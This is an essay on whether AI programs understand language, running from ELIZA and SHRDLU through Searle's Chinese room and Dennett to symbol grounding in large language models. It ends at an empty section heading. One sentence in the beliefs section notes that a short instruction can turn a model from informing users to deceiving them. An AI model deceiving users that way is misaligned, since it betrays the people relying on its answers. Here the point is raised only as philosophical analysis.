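# Machine understanding and intentionality: the Winograd-Flores critique and its application to large language models

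## The question and the programs that raised it

The debate over machine understanding concerns whether a computer that handles language well thereby understands what the words mean, and whether anything inside the computer is about the world, in the way that a belief about the weather is about the weather. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". The term is misleading because intending to do something is only one case of it. Memories and fears are also about something.

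Between 1976 and 1987, people who knew the artificial intelligence programs of the period well published three critiques of the field. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote one. Terry Winograd, who had built his best-known program at MIT, wrote another with the Chilean philosopher Fernando Flores, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman wrote the third. They mainly criticized programs that followed hand-written rules. Large language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain almost no hand-written rules about the subjects they discuss, so it is an open question how much of the old criticism still applies to them.

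### ELIZA

Weizenbaum developed ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first chatbot. A user typed a sentence on a remote typewriter and the program typed one back. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained in plain terms how the program worked and hoped that readers who followed the explanation would lose their awe of it.

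ELIZA has a list of keywords. Each keyword comes with templates for taking a sentence apart, and each template comes with patterns for putting a reply together. Weizenbaum's own example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scans it from left to right and finds the keyword "you". (Where a sentence has several keywords, the one with the highest rank wins.) It then tries the templates for "you" one after another. One of them is

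`(0 YOU 0 ME)`

where 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits, and falls into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The pattern that belongs to this template is

`(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)`

where 3 means that the third part goes here. Out comes WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU.

The program doesn't use the meaning of "hate". If a user typed "It seems that you zorp me", it would reply WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I ZORP YOU. A sentence without a keyword gets either a stock remark or a reply that the program made from an earlier sentence and saved. The sample conversation in Weizenbaum's paper ends with a saved reply. The user types only "Bullies", and the program produces a seemingly insightful question about whether that has to do with the boyfriend who made the user come, whom the user had mentioned near the start.

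A script is the set of keywords and templates for one kind of conversation. The famous script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back as questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the general mistake, known as the Eliza effect, of crediting a machine with understanding at the faintest hint of humanlike language.

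### SHRDLU

Winograd thought ELIZA lacked knowledge. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, a revised version of his doctoral thesis, illustrated the problem with a pair of sentences. In both, city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit to demonstrate, in one "because they feared violence" and in the other "because they advocated revolution". Any reader takes "they" to mean the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second, because the reader knows what councilmen are like, not because of the grammar.

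Nobody could hope to give a program everything that people know, so Winograd picked a very small world and tried to give his program all the relevant knowledge about it. The world had a table, a box, and some toy blocks and pyramids, shown on a display screen, with a simulated arm to move them. The program became known as SHRDLU.

The sample dialogue opens with the command "Pick up a big red block". SHRDLU's grammar of English, itself a collection of small programs, finds an imperative clause with the verb "pick up" and the noun group "a big red block". Other routines turn the noun group into a search: find an X such that X is a block, X is red and X is big. The search runs over a store of facts, which Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, prints in this form:

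```
(IS B1 BLOCK)
(COLOR-OF B1 RED)
(SUPPORT B1 B2)
```

The last line records that B1 supports B2. The program needs such facts for this command because the big red block has a green one on top of it, which must be moved before the arm can lift the red one. The procedure for clearing an object X checks whether X supports another object Y. If it does, the procedure gets rid of Y and checks again. Once X supports nothing, it records that the top of X is clear. Getting rid of Y calls a procedure that finds an empty spot on the table, and that procedure calls another to work out where the hand must go. Each procedure sets a goal for the next, and the resulting stack of goals is the program's plan. The arm moves the green block aside and lifts the red one, and the program prints OK.

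SHRDLU also consults its stored model while parsing. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. The parser first takes "the blue pyramid on the block" as the object to move. A routine checks the model and finds no blue pyramid on a block, so the parser backtracks and takes "the blue pyramid" as the object and "on the block in the box" as the destination.

Because the program keeps a record of its goals, it can answer questions about them. In the dialogue, Winograd asked why it had picked up a green pyramid, and it answered "TO GET RID OF IT." When he asked why it did that, it answered "TO CLEAN OFF THE RED CUBE." After he asked why three more times, the program had no goals of its own left to report and printed "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO."

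Winograd acknowledged that SHRDLU handled little of ordinary conversation. When someone says that a bottle of Coke fell on the table "and it broke", "it" means the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish, but the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox. A listener works this out from knowing what people do with polish and tools, and from what the speaker intends. SHRDLU had only the most primitive version of this ability, and Winograd later believed, as did Flores, that adding more rules would not supply the rest.

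### The view of mind behind the programs

In his 1971 account of SHRDLU, Winograd wrote that people notice recurring patterns in their experience and use them to build a mental model of objects, properties and events. Thinking, in his view, is manipulating the concepts that make up this model. He granted that nobody can directly observe a mind at work, and he claimed that his program had some informative parallels with human language use, not that it was a detailed psychological theory. Other writers went further. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* borrows the label "theoretical psychology" for artificial intelligence and defines psychology's task as finding the particular program that a given individual possesses.

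Written out as premises, the view has roughly this shape:

1. A mind contains representations, states that stand for other things and that the mind uses as standing for them.
2. Thinking consists in transforming these representations according to rules.
3. Acting consists in forming a plan, a description of steps toward a goal, and then executing it.

SHRDLU fits the description because Winograd built it to. The entry (SUPPORT B1 B2) is a representation, the clearing procedure is a rule, and the stack of goals is a plan. ELIZA fits it badly because it has rules for rearranging strings of words but no model of boyfriends or boats for the rules to work on. In both programs, though, the rules are explicit. A programmer wrote each one in a form that the program looks up and applies, and anyone with the program listing can find it.

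The critics disputed different premises. Winograd and Flores attacked the account of representation, Suchman attacked the account of plans, and Weizenbaum objected to the idea that a good enough procedure could take over any human decision.

### How a large language model differs

A large language model is a neural network, which in practice means a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. It begins, as ELIZA did, with a string of text. A first step cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, often a hundred thousand or more. The network replaces each token with a vector, a row of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through dozens of layers. In each layer the vector for a token takes in something from the vectors of the tokens before it, in proportions that depend on the weights, so that "bank" after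 "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" after "savings". From the last vector in the text the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ on the list and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software around the network picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again to get the next one.

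The weights start as random numbers and are adjusted by training, not chosen by a programmer. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the training task as predicting a hidden part of a text. In the models behind chatbots, the hidden part is the next token. Suppose the text is "She was thirsty and asked for a glass of", and the next token is "water". If the network gives "water" a probability $p$ of 0.1, its error, measured as $-\ln p$, is about 2.3. The training program uses a standard method from calculus to find whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens. If the probability of "water" later rises to 0.6, the error on this example falls to about 0.5.

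The network produced by this stage continues text, which is different from answering a question or following an instruction. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, human ratings of its replies, and tasks, such as programming, whose results a computer can check. This training changes the same weights and does not add a table of facts.

The question "can the table pick up blocks?" in Winograd's dialogue shows how SHRDLU differs from a current language model. SHRDLU printed NO because its dictionary listed "pick up" as requiring an animate subject and "table" as inanimate. A language model will also answer no, but nobody gave it such a marker. Whatever produces the answer is somewhere in the weights, and it takes experiments to find out where and in what form. A language model does have explicit rules in the code that people wrote to split up the text and multiply the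 vectors, but that code contains nothing about tables. Developers also give models written instructions in ordinary English, but these enter the network as tokens like any other text.

When a language model operates as an agent, which can use tools and act on the results, explicit rules return in the code around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that composes the prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, and keeps the loop of reasoning, acting and observing going without a person steering each step.

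### Four things that "understanding" may mean

In 2022 a survey asked researchers in natural-language processing whether they agreed that a model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% of the 480 respondents agreed and 49% disagreed. Some of that disagreement was surely about the machines, but some probably arose because "understand" can mean several things.

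When a guest asks a host, "Could I have some water?", people who say the host understood may mean only that the host responded as the request calls for, by fetching a glass or asking "Still or sparkling?" Understanding in this sense is competent use, regardless of what goes on inside the host. The difficulty is how wide the competence has to be. BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human scores on a test about arguments, but researchers then noticed that words such as "not" were clues to many of the answers. Mitchell and Krakauer recount that when the researchers altered the test to remove the clue, BERT's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing. A good score on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of competent use, let alone of understanding in any stronger sense.

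The host may also have an inner model of the situation, a structure that mirrors the kitchen and allows predictions about it, such as that the glasses are in the cupboard and that a glass will not hold water upside down. A system can have such a model without using language competently. Winograd noted that "Can you give me a match?" has the grammar of a question but serves as a request. A kitchen robot designed like SHRDLU might have a perfect inventory of taps and glasses but no knowledge of that convention. If someone asked it "Could I have some water?", it would determine that this was possible and print YES, but it would not bring the water.

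For the host's word "water" to refer, it must connect with actual water, so the question of understanding also involves intentionality. A good inner model seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A host who believes that water is a chemical element has a poor model of water but still means water by the word. SHRDLU had an excellent model of its blocks, but the blocks were only shapes on a screen and entries in its store. Sceptics about language models make this point with the word "tickle". A language model can use the word correctly, but they argue that understanding it requires connecting it with a sensation, and that a language model can connect it only with other words.

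Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the dispute to three questions, which correspond fairly well to these three senses. They ask whether talk of understanding is a category error because the model associates tokens only with other tokens, whether the model forms something like human concepts, and, if it doesn't, whether correlation on a huge scale could serve the same purpose.

Their list leaves out a fourth sense, caring and being answerable. A host who replies "Of course" when a guest asks for water has made a commitment, and the guest can fairly complain if no water comes. The host may speak the language perfectly, know the kitchen and mean water by "water", and still not care whether the guest is thirsty. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, ELIZA printed I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED, although nobody felt sorry. Caring can also occur without competent use. A nurse who does not know the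 patient's language may see the dry lips, bring a glass of water, and feel bad about coming late.

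## Whether a machine's states can be about anything

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a computer program is not enough to give a machine intentionality, however well the program handles language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) discussed a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers no, as a person would, although the story doesn't say. It can do this because it contains information about what usually happens in restaurants.

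Searle accepted the use of such programs to study the mind but rejected the claim, which he called "strong AI", that a computer with the right program literally understands the stories. He wrote that his argument would apply equally to SHRDLU, ELIZA and any other computer simulation of mental phenomena.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules identify Chinese symbols only by shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to which others. People outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks.

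Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the argument into premises:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of operations on symbols, and the operations take no account of what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore, programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

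The room supports premise 3, because the man in it seems to have all the form and none of the content.

Searle denied only that running a program would be enough for a machine to think. He thought that brains are machines and that they think, and he left open whether people could build a thinking machine out of silicon. He added that, since brains cause minds, anything else that causes a mind needs causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's. This doesn't settle much until someone says which powers count. Churchland and Churchland (1990) pointed out in *Could a Machine Think?* that some of the brain's powers, such as the power to smell bad when it rots, are irrelevant to having a mind.

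### Three replies

Some researchers replied to Searle that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. This "systems reply" is an objection to premise 3. If it is right, running the program does produce understanding, even though the man does not understand Chinese.

Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and since he doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concluded that the system doesn't either. That inference looks weak. A laptop with English menus can run an imitation of an old Japanese games console whose menus are in Japanese. The imitated console is entirely inside the laptop, but its menus are still in Japanese. Searle anticipated something like this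 and replied that the English-speaking part of the man knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese-processing part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But his opponents dispute that claim about the Chinese-processing part. His stronger objection was that their only reason to credit the system with understanding was its good answers, when the question was whether good answers are enough.

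The "robot reply" puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. People who give this reply can accept premise 3, but they deny that premise 1 covers everything relevant about the machine, because the robot's symbols are also causally connected to things in the world. Searle saw this as a concession that thinking is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Again, this shows what the man knows, but the reply was about the robot. The question of whether such connections make symbols refer to things is called the symbol grounding problem.

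In the "brain simulator reply", the program copies the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Anyone who denies that this program understands would seemingly have to deny that the speaker does. This is again an objection to premise 3, since it implies that the right form is enough for understanding. Searle responded by imagining water pipes in place of the neurons. The man opens and closes valves according to the program, each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the right answer comes out. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states, just as a computer simulation of digestion cannot digest a pizza.

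Much of the disagreement is about whether understanding is like digestion, as Searle's argument requires, or like addition, as his opponents' arguments require. A simulated stomach digests nothing, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add. The water-pipe example doesn't show which comparison is right.

### The luminous room

The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they denied that he was entitled to premise 3. They thought this premise begged the question against his opponents, and that his conclusion depended almost entirely on it. To show how such an argument can go wrong, they made up a parallel one. In it, electricity and magnetism are forces, the essential property of light is luminance, and forces by themselves do not suffice for luminance, so electricity and magnetism do not suffice for light. The argument is supported by a thought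 experiment in which a man in a dark room waves a magnet up and down. According to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's theory, he is making electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

The argument fails because light does consist of electromagnetic waves. The man is waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about $10^{15}$, to produce waves anyone can see. Similarly, the Churchlands argued, the apparent absence of meaning in Searle's room does not show that symbol manipulation can never produce it.

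Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical powers that explain light, whereas formal symbols have no power except to bring about the next step of the program. He also offered an argument for premise 3 that doesn't rely on how the room looks. He imagined reading the Chinese symbols as chess moves while a woman at the window read them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the symbols makes one reading correct, he said, so they have no meaning of their own.

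This works well for a handful of symbols but less well for thousands of exchanges, because the woman at the window would have to keep revising her dictionary to get sensible predictions out of each new answer, while someone who reads Chinese could keep using the same one. So some readings fit the symbols better than others. Searle could still say that even a reading that works is somebody's reading, and that the meaning comes from the reader.

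### Multiplying the weights

Unlike Schank's program, which contained information about restaurants, a language model's program has no such entries. To test whether the Chinese room depends on them, suppose the rule book contains a trained network instead. The man receives a slip of Chinese text and follows short English instructions to do the network's whole calculation by hand. He then rolls dice to choose a symbol according to the resulting probabilities, copies it out and starts again. With a hundred billion weights and one multiplication per second, each symbol would take him more than 3,000 years.

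The time doesn't matter to Searle, who held that a slow thinker would still be a thinker. The man understands no more Chinese than before. His instructions are still explicit rules, now about arithmetic instead of restaurants, and he can follow them without knowing what any symbol means. Premise 1 therefore holds for language models too.

The Churchlands argued that a neural network transforms vectors rather than manipulating symbols according to rules, so the Chinese room argument would not apply to it even if the argument were sound. Searle answered that a serial computer can perform any computation that a parallel network can. He also imagined a "Chinese gym" in which English speakers who know no Chinese do the work of the neurons. The Churchlands replied that no single neuron understands English either, and that a gym on the scale of the brain would need at least $10^{14}$ people, the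 populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If someone did assemble it faithfully, they thought, we should assume by default that it would think. That is a good answer to the gym, but it doesn't show that transforming vectors exempts a network from Searle's argument, because language models run as programs on digital computers and multiplying vectors is as formal as looking up a keyword.

Learning does weaken another part of Searle's argument. He wrote in 1980 that the apparent intentionality of computers is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them. This is plausible for Schank's program, whose programmers chose its information about restaurants. Nobody chose a weight in a language model to stand for anything about restaurants. If the model's states get their meaning from people, most of it must come from users or from the people who wrote the training text, because the programmers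 supplied very little.

The premises also leave out the history of the weights. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery may be physically identical, but only the genuine one is money, because of where it came from. According to some theories, the content of an internal state depends on history in a similar way. If such a theory is right, a trained network could have states about restaurants even if premise 3 is true, because their content would come from the training and not from the form alone. Searle concludes that a program by itself doesn't suffice for a mind. It doesn't follow that a program with the right history lacks content, and the man multiplying the weights can't see that history.

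An article in the newsletter Nonzero made the bolder claim that language models fatally undermine the Chinese room argument. It argued that Searle made representing the meanings of symbols a condition of understanding, and that language models have a way to do this, in what it called a map of semantic space. A reader objected that "map of semantic space" was only a label, and that someone else could label the same numbers differently. The reader had a point, because the closeness of the vectors for "hamburger" and "sandwich" is a fact about numbers. Showing that it is also a fact about food requires a theory of what makes one thing represent another.

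### Original and derived intentionality

The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because the person who wrote it meant milk. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The shopper's thought about milk doesn't seem to need anyone to interpret it, and so has original intentionality. Searle called the original kind "intrinsic" and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, identified it with conscious intentionality. If he was right, whether a language model's states are about anything in their own right is a question about consciousness.

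Derived intentionality is much easier to have, and the text that language models produce may well have it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that the models are cultural technologies like photocopiers or printing presses. They argue that even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. But they think the idea has difficulty with cases where a model seems to refer to something new. If a model makes up a name for something and uses it consistently, no earlier human use can determine what the name refers to. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* finds a different source of derived meaning in the intentions behind the system's design.

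In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that a language model cannot plausibly have the right kinds, so its outputs have no literal meaning. This is a stronger claim than Searle's. His Chinese room argument allows people outside the room to treat the answers as meaningful Chinese, provided they don't conclude that the man or the program meant anything by them.

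The distinction is harder to apply to a language model's internal states than to its text. Users read the text, but hardly anyone reads the vectors in the middle layers, and no author meant anything by them. If those vectors are about anything, it is hard to see who made them so. The natural alternatives are that they are about something in their own right or that they are about nothing.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, test the first alternative against several theories of representation. Informational theories require a state to carry information about something, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Causal theories require the right causal link between the state and the thing. Structural theories require the relations among states to mirror relations in the world, as on a map. Teleosemantic theories require the state to have the function of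 standing for something, for example as a result of natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each theory, and they cite experiments on the networks' internals as support. Someone who shares Searle's view of intrinsic intentionality can accept all those experiments and reply that none of the theories captures intrinsic intentionality. Evidence about networks can therefore strengthen the case for representation, but it can't by itself settle which theory is correct.

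### Dennett's alternative

Daniel Dennett thought the search for original intentionality was a mistake. His account, set out at length in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), uses the example of a person playing against a chess computer. She can assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so expect it to take an undefended queen. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. She can't predict the computer's moves by tracing its circuits, and usually can't by reading its program either. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well and no simpler description predicts it as well.

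The second condition matters because without it nearly everything would have beliefs. Dennett's example was a lectern. One could predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but anyone can make the same prediction without mentioning beliefs.

ELIZA does badly on this test. Someone who credits it with concern for the user will not predict WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I ZORP YOU, but someone who knows the keyword rule will predict it exactly. SHRDLU does better, because "It wants the red block and believes that the green one is on top" correctly predicts that the arm will move the green block first. Such predictions work only within the world of blocks, and a programmer with the program listing could do at least as well by following the stack of goals.

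Calculating with a large language model's weights gives the exact probability of every next token, but the calculation is a very complex description of the model. "It just predicts the next word" is simple but doesn't tell anyone which word to expect. If a user asks for a vegetarian dinner without nuts, supposing that the model knows what pesto usually contains and is trying to meet the request gives a useful prediction of its reply. Dennett's view therefore supports attributing at least some beliefs to language models, provided that such predictions hold up across many situations.

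Searle would say that Dennett has changed the subject. When people objected that we know other human minds only through behaviour, he answered that the problem was what we attribute to other people, not how we know that they have it. He conceded that we would find it irresistible to ascribe intentionality to a robot that behaved like a human being, but said we would withdraw the ascription if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. Dennett doesn't think finding a mechanism is a reason to withdraw it, because human beliefs have a mechanism behind them too.

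Searle also took it as given that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and counted any theory that says otherwise as refuted. Dennett allowed that a thermostat might be a very simple limiting case of a believer, with no sharp line between it and us. Searle's position keeps the ordinary meaning of "belief" but gives little guidance about unfamiliar systems, because its only test is whether they have the brain's causal powers, which nobody can list. Dennett's gives a test that people can apply, but it counts some very simple things as believers. A chapter of a Leiden thesis, *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models*, takes this practical approach further. It sets aside whether the models have "real" understanding and examines when it is reasonable for people to think of them as if they did.

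### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses "inflationism" for the view that language models have mental states of some kind and "deflationism" for the view that they don't. Most writers on either side make claims about only one or a few capacities, but Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They leave aside only consciousness.

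They begin with what anyone can observe, that the model answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than with the network's mathematics or a theory of mind such as Searle's. They then argue from connections between mental capacities: answering a question implies knowing something, knowing it implies believing it, and acting implies intending. They consider it a fallacy to infer "it has no mind" from "it is just a computation." If a critic says that a model lacks some requirement for thinking, such as a body or intrinsic intentionality, they reply either that the model has it or that thinking doesn't require it, often by pointing to how much human beings vary. They treat made-up facts and bad reasoning in much the same way, since people are fallible too.

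The argument is weak because "answer" can mean two things. SHRDLU answered "why did you do that?", and an automatic door, in one of Searle's examples, "knows" when to open. Producing suitable words doesn't imply knowledge. Answering implies knowledge only if it means telling someone what one knows, as a person does, and the critics dispute whether the model does that. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, clarifies this difference. People converse for reasons. Someone asks a question because she wants to know something and believes that the hearer may know it. A language model "answers" in this fuller sense only if it too speaks for reasons.

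Cappelen and Dever argue that their starting observations are not metaphor, loose talk or pretence. Ordinary reliance on chatbots gives this claim some support. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, points out that chatbots already provide vital health information and that people may sometimes do better to trust chatbots than other people. It would be odd to take medical advice from a chatbot while only pretending that it had given any. But people also rely on thermometers without supposing that a thermometer tells them anything in the way a nurse does.

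Cappelen and Dever argue that models perform speech acts and therefore have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, in a paper forthcoming in a volume that Cappelen co-edits, assume almost the same connection between meaningful speech and intention, but argue that models' outputs mean nothing because models can't plausibly have the right intentions. More examples of fluent conversation will not settle this disagreement, because both sides already accept that models converse fluently.

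A more specific objection is that a language model plays roles and so has no stable beliefs. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrated this in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A model generates a claim to have thought of an object, answers several questions and finally reveals, say, a mouse. If the user regenerates the last reply, the new one may name a hamster, which fits the earlier answers equally well. A person would have had one object in mind from the start, but the model had only probabilities for what to print next, and the "thought" it reported belonged to a character in the conversation. A model that can keep private notes could record "mouse" and stick to it, but the objection applies beyond this game. The same network can generate arguments for and against a flat Earth, and it never stops playing roles to show what it believes.

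This is probably the best argument against reading a model's beliefs off its statements, and Dennett's approach makes it a matter of evidence, because a belief should help to predict behaviour when a question is reworded and in other tasks. Readers of the Nonzero article discussed earlier models that failed in this way. The models could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Someone who believes that she is his mother normally also believes that he is her son. One reader got the right answer from Google's Gemini by adding that the son was a famous film star, and suggested that people have similar trouble recalling a fact in the less familiar direction.

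Role play can even be evidence that a model has a belief. Asked for the capital of France, a model told to play a helpful guide answers Paris, and the same model told to play a liar has to avoid that answer. The simplest explanation may be that the network contains one piece of information and uses it differently in each role. Desires are harder to identify, because a one-sentence instruction can change what the model appears to want from informing the user to deceiving them. A desire to follow instructions could explain both cases, but attributing it to the model is justified only if it also predicts what the model does when instructions conflict or don't cover the situation.

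## Whether the words of a text-trained model refer to things

If a language model has beliefs about Paris, something in the model must be about Paris. But a model trained only on text has had no contact with the city except through what people wrote about it. This is a case of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. The problem is to explain how a machine's symbols can mean something in themselves, and not just to the people who read them.

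### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word would only lead to more unfamiliar words. The example resembles Searle's Chinese room, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Harnad asked what makes symbols meaningful, a separate question from whether the machine understands anything. He was also more hopeful than Searle. He proposed connecting the symbols to sensory images and to the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. Neural networks would learn to detect these features.

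The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar problem for language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on neighbouring desert islands send each other messages over a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the islanders itself.

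The octopus knows the statistics of the messages thoroughly, but it has no link between the word "coconut" and coconuts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that if the octopus suddenly had to determine which object was a coconut, its skill with the word wouldn't help. It also cannot find out what the islanders meant to achieve with their messages. This matters because Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the form of language (its marks, pixels or bytes) and something outside language, especially a speaker's communicative intent. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, quotes their conclusion that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

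Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when an islander asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. This counts against Bender and Koller's prediction but not against their definition of meaning. In 2021 Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine pieces of language by probability without any meaning behind them. The phrase became the best-known slogan of the sceptical view.

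Sceptics about this argument reply that the form of a text depends partly on the world its author was describing. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from records of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment that supports the comparison, in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, a text-trained model, a few colour names with their computer codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. GPT-3 produced good codes for other colour names. It may have memorized some of these, since web pages are full of colour codes, but it also did well in a similar test with compass directions on small grids of text characters, even when the researchers rotated the grids. It seems to have learned from text how colours relate to one another and how directions do, so that a few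 examples were enough to connect the words to the codes and grids.

If so, Bender and Koller underestimated what a system can learn from form. But whether the octopus can learn what "coconut" refers to is a different question from whether the word refers to coconuts when the octopus sends it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, separate the two because people often use words that refer to things they couldn't identify.

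### Five kinds of grounding

Language models compute with vectors instead of Harnad's symbols, and training places the vectors for related words near one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because the vectors still seem to be connected only to other vectors. They call the new version the vector grounding problem. They also found that researchers were using "grounding" for five different things:

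| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in the conversation takes "dog" to mean |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs |

They think only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. If "dog" gets its meaning from a mental picture of a dog, someone still has to explain what makes the picture a picture of a dog. They raise this objection to Harnad's own proposal.

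A matching structure isn't enough to explain reference either. Suppose a network contains three states whose order matches the sizes of three towns. The same order also matches the ages of three children and the prices of three cheeses. Such matches are so easy to find that, if matching were enough for representation, almost any state would represent almost anything. GPT-3's success with colours therefore shows that it had learned a structure that fits colours, but a theory of reference still has to explain why that structure is about colours.

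Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether a model with referential grounding understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding would achieve if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least settle whether a model's false statements are false about something. People who ask whether a model understands want to know this, but also much more.

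### A word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen begin with two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail in the shape of the words. In the second, a student named Luke texts the sentence to a friend. Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one short article, which wrongly credited him with a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

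So Luke's beliefs can't be what connects his word to Peano, and he has no experience of Peano either. In a tradition going back to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, the connection is historical. Luke got the name from an article, whose author got it from someone else, and the chain leads back to people who used the name for Peano himself. This view is called externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam's example was a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches. If she points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches.

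Suppose a language model trains on Luke's article and prints the same sentence. The model received only a string of characters, but that string has a history that leads back to Peano, and the model doesn't need access to that history any more than Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's word refers to Peano if the model belongs to a community of speakers who use the name for him. They don't claim to have proved that the model belongs to such a community, but they argue that its lack of experience with the things it mentions doesn't exclude it.

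Membership in a speech community may require some intention. Kripke held that someone who receives a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, his use of it does not refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need an implicit intention to follow the community's use, but they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for small children, who use names successfully without knowing what a speech community is.

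They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would grant that his "Peano" refers to Peano. This is good evidence that reference doesn't require seeing or touching things, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and readers will assume he has the implicit intentions that are in doubt for a model.

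### A word's role among other words

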